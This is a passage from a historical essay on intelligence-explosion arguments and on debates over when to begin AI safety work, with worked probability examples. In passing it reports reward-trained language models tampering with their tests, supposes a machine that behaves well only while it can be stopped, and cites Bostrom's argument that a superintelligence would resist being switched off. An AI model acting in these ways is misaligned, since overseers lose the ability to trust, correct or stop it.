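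They also use *r*, but define it slightly differently from the exponent above, as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort spent so far doubles. Software has doubled when the same hardware can run twice as many copies of the AI, or when the AI has improved by an equally useful amount. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software doubles the research workforce, so progress speeds up if *r* is greater than 1, the same threshold as before.

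Their median estimate is 1.2. They started from image recognition data collected by the research group Epoch and adjusted the figure for differences between those data and their scenario.

| Step | Running estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency in image recognition for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting | 4 |
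| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as the field matures, up to 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these adjustments are judgements that affect the result. Without the doubling in the second row, for example, the estimate in the fifth row would be about 0.85, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60 percent. That percentage follows mostly from the choice of range, because about 58 percent of the range lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they use.

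An *r* of 1.2 also gives a much gentler acceleration than the word "explosion" suggests. Under the paper's central assumptions about how much extra researchers get in one another's way and how much fixed hardware holds them back, each doubling of software takes about 3 percent less time than the last, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.05 in the growth equation. At the low end of the paper's range, each doubling takes 37 percent more time than the last, and at the high end, 14 percent less time.

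Most of the speed in their median case therefore comes from the first jump, when the automated researchers start work. They estimate that this makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They give about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten years into that time. Progress would stop when software reached its limits, which they place, largely by guesswork, 6 to 16 factors of ten away. They describe the model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in its exact numbers.

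The estimate is still useful because it lets Chalmers's thesis be tested against evidence. By 2026, AI companies were publishing their own measurements of how much AI sped up their research. The estimate also shows that the proportionality thesis may be close to a borderline case. If so, a few years of rapid progress are more likely than either no explosion or an unlimited one.

### One project or the whole economy

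How fast machines improve is a separate question from whether the improvement is concentrated in one project or spread across the economy. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, in posts later collected as a book. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could build an AI that rewrote its own program and overtook the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought that growth might become very fast but that a large part of the economy would share in it.

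Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help it make better tools. He argued that investors would be foolish to believe such a company could outgrow the world economy. He compared it to the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. Engelbart's ideas were excellent, and they spread to others. Hanson expected advances in AI to spread in the same way, because useful knowledge consists of many small pieces that companies buy, copy and leak.

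Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools, however good they became, did not improve the most important part, the human brains using them. An AI that improved its own design would be improving the source of the improvements, which nothing in economic history had done. He also argued that a few million years of fairly modest changes to an ape's brain had produced a species that built cities and went to the moon, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from other apes.

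Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed even more about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to rely on general patterns that had already worked in other cases. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, the farming economy doubled about every thousand years, and the industrial economy doubles about every fifteen. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months for the whole economy at once. Yudkowsky thought three growth rates were too few to support a law, and that it was better to reason about causes when the cause was new.

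So far the evidence on where growth happens favours Hanson. The leading AI systems need enormous amounts of human writing and very expensive hardware, and several companies have built systems of similar ability within months of one another. Yudkowsky did better on how AI would work. A few general learning methods, rather than a vast collection of separately designed parts, produced systems that can do many kinds of task. Neither result settles what would happen once AI does most of the research, since a small lead could grow quickly if progress accelerates. What happens at that stage would also affect how much warning governments get.

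Awret reports that Hanson accepted all three of Chalmers's premises. Hanson objected in 2012 that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because ordinary growth would lead to superintelligence anyway. IQ scores, for example, had been rising by about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that this would add 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people above the present human range, but nowhere near as far above it as a person is above a mouse. He thought economic and cultural growth might do more, but saw no reason to expect it to produce a gap that large within a few centuries.

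### Wars, bans and second thoughts

Chalmers considered defeaters a more serious obstacle than any of the doubts about growth. He divided them into situational ones, such as a global war or an energy shortage, and motivational ones, in which people or machines decide not to build the next system. He thought motivational defeaters were more likely. People might lose enthusiasm as the event came closer, governments might ban the research, or the machines might conclude that creating successors was against their interests.

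When Chalmers discussed this at West Point, someone asked whether the American government might try to prevent human-level AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. The cadets and staff generally agreed that it would not, since a foreign power would then be more likely to develop it first. Vinge had given much the same reason for thinking prevention hopeless. Chalmers said only that it wasn't obvious that a ban could last indefinitely.

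The phrase "absent defeaters" therefore limits what the argument can predict. Someone who accepts all three premises still has to estimate how likely people are to stop developing AI, and that depends partly on what people decide after hearing the argument. Someone who fears superintelligence could prepare by trying to bring about a defeater.

### What "within centuries" tells people to do

In his commentary, the philosopher Prinz (2013) wrote that human-level AI would come in a matter of centuries and that each further step would take decades. He concluded that superintelligence might be likely, but that "it's not coming within our lifetimes or the lifetimes of anyone alive today", unless people learned to live much longer. According to Awret, Prinz also argued that there is nothing to worry about because humanity is doomed whether or not it is already living in a simulation.

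Prinz read "within centuries" as an earliest date, but it is a latest date, and it allows for an arrival in 30 years as well as one in 300. Chalmers had used the longer period to make his premises easier to accept. He thought human-level AI had a better than even chance of arriving before 2100. Some children alive in 2010 will still be living then, so his estimate left a real chance that superintelligence would arrive within their lifetimes, even if it came several decades after human-level AI.

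Chalmers drew the opposite practical conclusion from the same argument. McDermott had said that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war deserved the attention more, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had said the same of people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that a topic can be important even if others are more important. He wrote that if there was even a 1 percent chance of an intelligence explosion in the next century, at least a hundred or so people should be thinking hard about it now. That would still leave thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment. He conceded that the hundred might achieve nothing, but thought that nobody could judge this without first doing much of the thinking.

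## 2014–2016: the same forecast read as a reason to start and as a reason to wait

Chalmers had wanted a hundred or so people to think hard about an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a general audience. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine would pursue whatever goal its builders gave it, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Its builders would therefore need to know how to control it before they built it.

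Much of the public dispute was about timing, but a few critics denied that superhuman AI was possible at all. In 2016 a Stanford panel of AI researchers wrote that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, complained that the panel gave no argument for this (Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*).

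### The case for waiting

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in an interview that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that Mars might one day be crowded and people there might die of pollution, but that nobody could do anything productive about it now. He thought evil AI was perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away. Splinter carries the interview as *The case against killer robots*, and Robohub (2015) linked to it on 27 February 2015. Ng used the comparison again at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. In a written version, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity*, he added that people hadn't even landed on Mars yet.

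Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was distant. Translation programs had processed nearly all the text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than a person who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI needed significantly different algorithms. He was right that programs learned from far more text than people do, and language models still do. But they now translate well, so at least for translation this difference was not the obstacle it seemed.

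He also thought the fear did harm. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was covering up a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, put any danger decades away rather than centuries. According to one reader's summary in a 2015 forum thread titled *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, LeCun said that important issues would arise when human-level AI was near, and that until then people should talk about them but not act. In February 2016 he wrote on Facebook that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and at least a few decades off. He thought it would take a series of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off.

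LeCun's best-known comparison, with jet engines, came later. In June 2023 he told the BBC, as TechSpot reported, that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet by then, just as nobody had invented human-level AI by 2023. In an interview with Time he set the example in 1960. He said nobody would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, and that airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning.

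### The case for starting

Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek made the comparison with an alien message slightly before Bostrom's book appeared. Their Independent article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), was online by 22 April 2014, when the blogger Eugene Wei quoted the comparison in *We should take Skynet seriously*. If a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would not just tell it to call on arrival and promise to leave the lights on. Yet they saw little serious research on the dangers of AI outside a few non-profit institutes. In Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as Time retells it, the aliens send an email giving 30 to 50 years' notice and receive an automatic out-of-office reply.

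Russell published his asteroid comparison in 2019 as an answer to Ng. He wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution, because nobody can say in advance how long one will take.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex*, addressed people who accepted the forecast but saw no reason to act on it. His essay *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work*, of 29 May 2015, has five premises:

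1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, it will eventually create human-level AI.
2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above the human level.
3. Such AI will eventually be so powerful that human survival depends on its goals.
4. Research done now can improve the chance of getting those goals right.
5. Since people can start now, they probably should, because it is unwise to wait until the need is obvious.

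Alexander gave each of the first three premises a probability of more than 95 percent and the last two around 50 percent. If the last two are 50 percent each, and each estimate assumes the earlier premises are true, the probability that all five are true is a little over 21 percent. That is low for a conclusion but may be high enough to justify a small research effort.

His commenters had mostly accepted the first three premises and rejected the fourth. In one comparison, if Turing had tried to solve computer crime in 1945, he might have recommended locking the punch cards where German spies couldn't read them. Alexander replied that the early work was philosophical and concerned problems that would affect many possible designs. One was that a system that learns from rewards may find a way to seize the reward without doing the task. Language models trained with rewards have since done something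 similar, sometimes tampering with the tests they were supposed to pass.

Alexander also doubted that later researchers could manage without a head start. A machine might behave well only while people could stop it, so tests on weaker machines could mislead researchers. The step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take only days or months. Even without such surprises, he thought 25 years, roughly the wait AI researchers then expected, was not long for problems like these. Philosophers had failed for 345 years to find a general solution to Pascal's Wager, the problem of how a very small chance of an enormous reward should affect a decision.

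In the forum thread *SSC Discussion*, one reader argued that the first premise leaves out an important number, the probability that humanity destroys itself before it builds such AI. Someone who puts that probability at 99 percent has little reason to worry about AI now. The same reader thought that most of the dispute came from different timelines. Another reader said that, in his experience, sceptics didn't believe AI would want to hurt people.

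Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, gave the argument its largest audience in a June 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it*. His version assumes that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. It leaves out compounding growth. Harris said the rate of progress doesn't matter because any progress will eventually lead to human-level AI. That isn't quite right, because gains that shrink fast enough add up to a limit, which could be below the human level. Chalmers used a series of this kind to show how an intelligence explosion might fail.

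Without a growth rate, the argument also gives no date, but Harris didn't think it needed one. He called any appeal to the time horizon "a total non sequitur", since nobody knows how long it will take to create the conditions for building superintelligence safely. He was right that "hundreds of years" is not a reason to wait for someone who has no idea how long the work takes. But if the work were known to take 30 years, a distance of 200 would be an excellent reason to wait. Harris admitted he had little to offer on what the work should be. He recommended that more people think about it, and suggested something like a Manhattan Project on how to avoid an arms race and build AI in line with human interests.

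### Taking the comparisons apart

Each comparison makes its conclusion look obvious by fixing facts that are uncertain in the case of AI.

| Comparison | Warning | Lead time | Can people study the hazard in advance? | What early work displaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpopulation on Mars | Generations | Short compared with the warning | No, there is no colony | Work on present problems, such as jobs |
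| Turbojet in 1930 | Tests and early accidents | Decades, mostly after the first engine runs | Hardly | Work on inventing the engine |
| Alien message | A few decades, if the message is true | Unknown | Only in general terms | Nothing that its authors mention |
| Asteroid in 2069 | Fifty years, with an exact date | Unknown | Yes, with telescopes and probes | Almost anything, since the threat is certain |

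A Martian colony of one million people that grew by 2 percent a year would double every 35 years and take about 350 years to reach a billion. Its government could count the inhabitants and stop admitting more. Waiting would be safe because overpopulation would develop slowly and visibly, but Ng gave no reason to think that the risks from AI would develop the same way. Russell objected that companies are spending heavily to build more capable AI, whereas nobody is trying to overcrowd Mars. He preferred to compare AI with a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. The planners would need to work on safety as part of that project, before anyone landed.

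The history of jets offers some support both for preparing early and for waiting. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930 and first ran one in 1937. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, killing 56 people, and investigators blamed metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin. Engineers had studied metal fatigue since the nineteenth century, when railway axles kept breaking, so someone in 1930 could have named the general hazard. But it took the actual aircraft to show where the failure would happen. Investigators confirmed the weakness by putting a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raising and lowering the pressure until it split.

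LeCun's comparison also depends on people surviving the accidents and learning from them. Time's editors added a note to his interview about the harm trial and error had done in aviation, but no crash could end aviation, let alone humanity. LeCun expects engineers to learn from the failures of weaker AI systems, and they can if stronger systems fail in the same ways. But they can't if Alexander was right that a machine might behave well until people can no longer stop it. The comparison also uses jets, a technology that became safe, whereas people gave up flying in hydrogen airships even though engineers had worked on them for decades.

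In the alien and asteroid comparisons, the threat is certain and the warning is long. Ng and LeCun would dispute that the same is true of AI. Nobody has sent a message announcing that human-level AI will arrive. People are also building it themselves, so they can slow down or stop, and they learn more about it as they go, whereas waiting would teach them little about aliens who send no further word.

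Acting early against an asteroid also has a physical advantage, because the effect of a push grows over time without further work. Changing the asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second moves it about 300 kilometres off course after a year. After fifty years, ignoring the details of orbits, the distance is almost 16,000 kilometres, more than the width of the Earth. Research, by contrast, gains value over time only if later researchers can build on it, and Ord had already asked in 2014 which kinds of early work do.

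### Agreeing on the date

Luke Muehlhauser had been executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on AI safety. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), he accepted the timeline in LeCun's Facebook post. He wrote that any risk was probably a few decades away and that he and Bostrom had been saying so all along.

They disagreed about the hazard. LeCun had in mind a malevolent machine, which somebody would have to design on purpose. Muehlhauser said he knew of nobody who worried about that, and quoted Russell's account of the danger. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. For example, a hospital system that has to minimise waiting times, with nothing in its objective about who gets treated,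 might do best by turning away the difficult cases.

If LeCun is right, ordinary engineering will prevent the mistake when the time comes, just as it prevents cars from being built without brakes. Russell thinks the fault is in the standard method of giving a machine a fixed objective. If so, researchers have to replace the method, which would probably take much longer than adding brakes to a finished design. Two people can therefore expect human-level AI in the same year and disagree about how early to start preparing, because they disagree about what could go wrong.

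For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum asked ten technologists when computers would be as capable as brains. Hanson answered that it would take about a century if people managed to emulate brains, and two to four centuries if they didn't. He based the longer range on an informal survey he had made some years earlier, in which AI researchers typically thought that their own subfields had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability in the previous 20 years. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. The method is open to objection because it assumes that researchers can judge how far away the goal is and that progress won't speed up.

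The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave IEEE Spectrum a similar date, well over a hundred years away, and maybe many hundreds. He saw no point in having qualms about a world that nobody could yet imagine. Hanson thought that anyone without qualms about so large a change wasn't paying attention. Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur, expected such computers this century and had no qualms either, because she thought people would buy only friendly ones.

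Despite his qualms, Hanson did not want a large early effort. In a 2017 blog post, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he argued that the main reason to work on the problem early was the possibility of a sudden takeoff, which Yudkowsky had defended in their 2008 debate. If AI developed more gradually, later generations would understand it better and could do the work. He therefore favored waiting both because he thought AI was far off and because he expected some warning before it arrived.

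### What waiting costs, with and without warning

An invented example can separate these considerations. Suppose that human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in each year, given that it hasn't arrived already, and that the chance of its arriving within 80 years is 50 percent. The yearly chance is then about 0.86 percent, and

chance of arrival within *n* years = 1 − 0.5^(*n*/80)

Suppose also that preparation takes 25 years and is worthless until it is finished. If people start now, they will be unprepared only if AI arrives within 25 years, which has a chance of about 20 percent. Waiting 20 years to start would leave them unprepared if AI arrives within 45 years, which has a chance of about 32 percent. The delay raises the chance of being unprepared by about 13 percentage points, which is the chance that AI arrives between years 25 and 45.

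Shortening the preparation time doesn't reduce the risk added by waiting. If preparation takes only 5 years, the chance that AI arrives before it is finished is 4 percent when starting now and 20 percent when starting in 20 years, so the delay adds about 15 points. A longer timeline helps more. If the 50 percent chance is spread over 300 years, as someone between Ng and Hanson might think, the original delay adds only about 4 points. It would add even less if the yearly chance started near zero and rose later.

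Now suppose there will always be a warning 25 years before AI arrives. Anyone who starts preparing when the warning comes will finish in time, so if it hasn't come yet, waiting is as safe as starting now. The case for starting now largely disappears, even though the forecast is still measured in decades. The remaining reason to start now is that preparation may take longer than people think. If it takes 35 years, everyone who waited for the warning will be ten years late.

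The next table also covers shorter warnings. The yearly chance now applies to the announcement, and AI arrives a fixed number of years later. People who wait start preparing in 20 years, or on the day of the announcement if that comes sooner.

| Years of warning | Unprepared if work starts now | Unprepared if people wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| 10 | 12.2% | 26.2% |
| 20 | 4.2% | 19.5% |
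| 25 | 0% | 0% |

A longer warning does not steadily reduce the disadvantage of waiting. With twenty years of warning, the gap is about 15 points, slightly larger than with no warning, because people who waited are still five years short and unfinished preparation counts as complete failure in the example. If preparation were already quite useful when four fifths done, most of that gap would close.

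### Whether there would be a warning

In October 2017 Yudkowsky argued, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that nobody should count on such an alarm. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When two other people in the room were actors who ignored it, only 10 percent did. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back because they fear looking foolish, not because they want to save effort.

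*What's a fire alarm for* says that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. But when the alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can walk out without losing face. Yudkowsky thought that no event before human-level AI would let people who worry about AI act without losing face in the same way. They would have to act without such a signal. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) says that if they didn't, then in the average case they would not act until it was essentially over.

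He also argued that five years before an important invention arrives, it often looks decades away, even to the people who will make it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw the first one in 1942.

A reader of the MetaFilter thread on the essay objected that AI has had the opposite problem, because people had been predicting it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. The record of Good's predictions supports this, and Yudkowsky chose Wright and Fermi as examples because they were surprised. But his argument doesn't require experts to be surprised every time. Suppose that human-level AI would look distant to most experts in 95 percent of cases where it is distant, and in 60 percent of cases where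 it is five years away. Then the fact that it looks distant favours the longer timeline by only 1.6 to 1. Experts' impressions would have to be much more reliable than that to serve as a warning system.

Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, gave the most thorough reply. She pointed out that fire alarms do more than make it acceptable to leave; for example, they also provide evidence and carry some authority. Most of these effects can come in small amounts and from many sources, including surveys of researchers and public statements by respected people. People took precautions against nuclear weapons, damage to the ozone layer and the risks of recombinant DNA. She finds no single moment in any of these cases when worry became acceptable. She also suggested that people could deliberately build alarms for AI.

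In 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, listed achievements that he expected well before human-level AI, such as safe driverless cars and AI doctors. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American cities without causing general alarm. Warning signs like these are useful only if people have agreed beforehand how they will respond.

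The weakest part of the case for waiting may be the assumption that a distant arrival would come with plenty of warning. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that there would be little. If the software came late, it would run on very powerful hardware, so progress would be abrupt, as Vinge had also expected. By then, the long stall would have persuaded people that there was nothing to prepare for.

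Events have supported Grace's view that worry can become respectable without a single alarm. By June 2023, the head of OpenAI had said in an interview that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us", and Fortune (2023) set his remark beside LeCun's view that such fears were misplaced. But the same article is evidence for Yudkowsky's broader worry, since experts who had seen the same systems still disagreed about whether the danger was real. Years of argument reduce the useful warning. If a sign comes 25 years ahead and people dispute it for ten, they have 15 years left to do 25 years of work.

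### Where the four stand now

Ng told start-up founders in 2025 that AGI was overhyped and that, for a long time, people would be able to do many things that AI couldn't. In his 2023 essay *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson still rejected the story of a single system that suddenly improves itself beyond everyone's control.

In 2016 LeCun put any risk from AI a few decades off. In October 2024 he said that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, but he still expected engineers to make it safe as they built it. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta, formerly Facebook, to start a company that would build systems with a model of the physical world, because he doubted that language models could reach the human level.

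Russell has moved from asking for research to asking for legislation. In October 2025 he signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. He told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that the head of one AI company privately described an arms race that no company could leave and only governments could stop. The executive didn't expect governments to act until after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

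## 2014–2020: which preparations are worth making early

Ng and Russell argued about whether anyone should start preparing, but people who had already decided to start still had to choose how. Someone convinced by Bostrom's book in 2014 could research how to control machines that nobody had built, recruit other people, or earn money to give away in twenty years. A forecast that human-level AI will arrive this century is not enough to rank these options.

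### Five effects of timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when somebody does it. (An existential risk threatens humanity's survival or its whole long-term future.) He described one effect that favours late work and four that favour early work.

The effect that favours waiting is nearsightedness. People see a distant danger less clearly than a close one, so those who start early are more likely to work on the wrong thing. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years working to make self-improving AI safe. She may find that AI was not the largest risk, that her part of the problem was not the critical part, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She couldn't have known this at the start, but she would have depended less on luck if she had worked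 later.

Course setting means finding out whether an effort is going in the right direction and changing it if it isn't. An early correction is worth more because it improves all the work that follows. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. Making these gains early leaves more time to use them.

Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Invested money might double in two or three decades, but recruiting can do much better. Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could very well produce a hundred hours of labour later. A hundredfold increase over 30 years takes growth of about 17 percent a year. He expected growth to level off once the people easiest to interest had joined, and he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

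The remaining reason to start early is serial depth, the number of steps in a task that must follow one another. Suppose a safety problem requires six discoveries, each of which takes four years and builds on the one before. The work takes 24 years however many people join it, so even a huge budget in year 20 can't make up for a late start. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

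He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most of the research on specific risks until later. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. Those dates were 25 to 35 years away. He made an exception for early research that also serves course setting, self-improvement or growth, for example by showing whether a risk is credible, making the subject respectable in universities, or giving supporters something concrete to support.

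### The same hours, spent two ways

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on a better direction could produce ten times as much value. He doesn't say exactly what the tenfold gain is relative to, so the example below assumes an hour of well-timed research.

Suppose human-level AI will arrive in 30 years, and a small group has 10,000 hours to spend in each decade until then. An hour of research counts as 0.1 in the first decade, 0.3 in the second, and 1 in the third. The group could do research throughout, or spend the first decade recruiting and training people and then do research.

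| Decade | Research throughout | Recruiting first, then research |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Second | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Third | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 14,000 | 113,000 |

Recruiting first comes out eight times as valuable. It would still be more valuable, by 23,000 to 14,000, if each hour of recruiting produced only one good hour of research instead of ten. But this result is less secure than it looks, because the recruits eventually have to stop recruiting and do the research.

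The example also assumes that the group has all 30 years. If AI arrived after ten, the research would have been done close to the event and might count as 10,000, while the group that recruited would have many trained people and no time left. By this arithmetic, recruiting first still has the higher expected value unless the chance of such an early arrival is above about 90 percent. But the arithmetic treats every hour as equally valuable, however many hours other people have already put in.

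### When nobody knows the date

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, dropped that assumption. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. He compared a little extra work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (S, for soon) with a little extra work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years (L, for later).

His model assumes that we don't know how hard the problem is. It relies on an earlier essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, whose examples include building an economical fusion reactor and settling Goldbach's conjecture. Suppose a problem might take anything from 10 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, and that each of the five factors of ten in this range is equally likely to contain the amount needed. Raising the total effort from 10 to 100 researcher-years then adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising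 it from 100,000 to 1,000,000 also adds 20 points, but takes ten thousand times as much extra work. In general, the chance of success grows with the logarithm of the total effort *x*, so one more unit of work increases that chance by an amount proportional to 1/*x*.

The value *v* of extra work on each problem then compares as follows:

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

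Here *p* is the probability that people face the problem, *n* is how relevant present work will be, and *r* is the total work people will have done on it by the time they need the answer. Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from researchers at his institute.

| Ratio | What it compares | Median guess | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*(S)/*p*(L) | The chance of early arrival with the chance of late arrival | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
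| *n*(S)/*n*(L) | The relevance of today's work in each case | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| *r*(L)/*r*(S) | The total work that the late and early problems will get | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so extra work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at late arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. The main reason is the last row. If AI came late, many more people would have worked on the problem by then, so one person's contribution would be a small part of the total. But if it came early, the few people already working on it would be nearly the only ones who ever could. This advantage shrinks as the field grows. With the other two medians unchanged, early scenarios stop being the better target once the work expected before late arrival is only about three times the work expected before early arrival.

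Cotton-Barratt's second model assumed instead that today's work attracts later work in proportion, so a 1 percent increase now is still a 1 percent increase at the deadline, whenever that is. The formula becomes *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S), where *h* is the work people have done so far. With the median guess of 3 for the second ratio, the formula gives 0.66, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models.

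The models are more useful for identifying what the choice depends on than for making it. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest guess in every row of the table and about 150 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, and that people might be neglecting the case where AI arrives early.

The logarithm can also be challenged, as he acknowledged. It suits a problem whose difficulty is almost entirely unknown. But if people knew that the solution would take about 5,000 researcher-years, and only 500 were available before an early arrival, one more researcher-year would achieve nothing in the early case, and the neglect of that case would be no reason to work on it. The same is true if the work consists of steps that must be done in order and take 24 years in total, because nobody could finish it in time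 for AI that arrives in 15.

Cotton-Barratt suspected that people also avoid preparing for early arrival because they fear looking silly. Someone who rightly gives it a 1 percent chance will look back on the work as a waste 99 times in 100, and few people want to risk twenty years of their lives on those odds.

### An important technology with nothing to hold on to

Ord and Cotton-Barratt both assumed that some work done in advance would help. Garfinkel (2018) questioned this assumption in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists. He accepted that machines would probably eventually do everything people can do, and that this would change the world enormously, but he said it didn't follow that people should work on AI now.

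Garfinkel's example was an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well. The Englishman would be right that it matters more than almost anything else happening in his lifetime, but it is hard to name anything he could have done that would predictably benefit people today. He lacks what Garfinkel calls leverage. To have it, a person needs to find something that is not yet settled, that they can influence, and that will stay the way they change it.

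Garfinkel then looked for leverage in AI. Competition over AI might lead to a war between great powers, but hardly anyone had studied how likely that was, and even a fairly large war might not change the distant future. Early decisions about AI might become permanent, but apart from the major religions he could think of few human choices that had lasted so long, and people can seldom tell in advance which choices they should want to last. Accidents with very capable systems might be catastrophic, but most published arguments for this were older than the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. They often described a machine that first becomes brilliant and then receives a goal, whereas systems normally become capable while researchers train them towards a goal.

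English history fits part of Garfinkel's argument. Parliament passed its first factory law in 1802 to protect apprentices in cotton mills, and mill owners largely ignored it. In 1833, when people understood factories much better, Parliament passed a law that provided for paid inspectors. But the inspectors did some good for the children then working in the mills, whether or not their work makes any difference to people today. Garfinkel was asking how to influence the very long run. Someone who wants to prevent a disaster in 2040 for the sake of the people alive then needs much less influence over the future.

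A member of the audience objected that AI is unlike the steam engine because it solves problems itself. Garfinkel partly agreed. He thought people might hand over more and more decisions to machines until they could no longer take back control. He did not expect this soon, and if it took a thousand years, he doubted that anything people did now would much affect it.

He still favoured work on AI, because the arguments for other ways of improving the long-term future weren't decisive either, and probably fewer than a hundred people in the world were doing this work. He also rejected Ng's comparison with Mars as a reason to wait, since nobody could confidently put the chance of something dramatic within 30 years below about 1 percent. He was reluctant to recommend any substantial government policy, but thought it would be valuable to build expertise in government and better contact with industry.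 The careers charity 80,000 Hours (2020) interviewed him two years later and reported that he still supported expanding the field. His objection is therefore a stronger reason to doubt confident claims for early work, and to avoid early rules, than to oppose a small early effort.

### Five steps that all have to hold

Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, applied the same kind of scrutiny to his own job. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020), a talk to students at Stanford, he listed what had to be true for his work to matter and gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held:

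1. AGI would transform a world like the present one: 95 percent.
2. It could plausibly come within 50 years, and before anything else as disruptive: 60 percent.
3. Thinking ahead about it does good: 70 percent.
4. Its builders would use a good safety method if they had one: 70 percent.
5. His own research was the useful kind: 50 percent.

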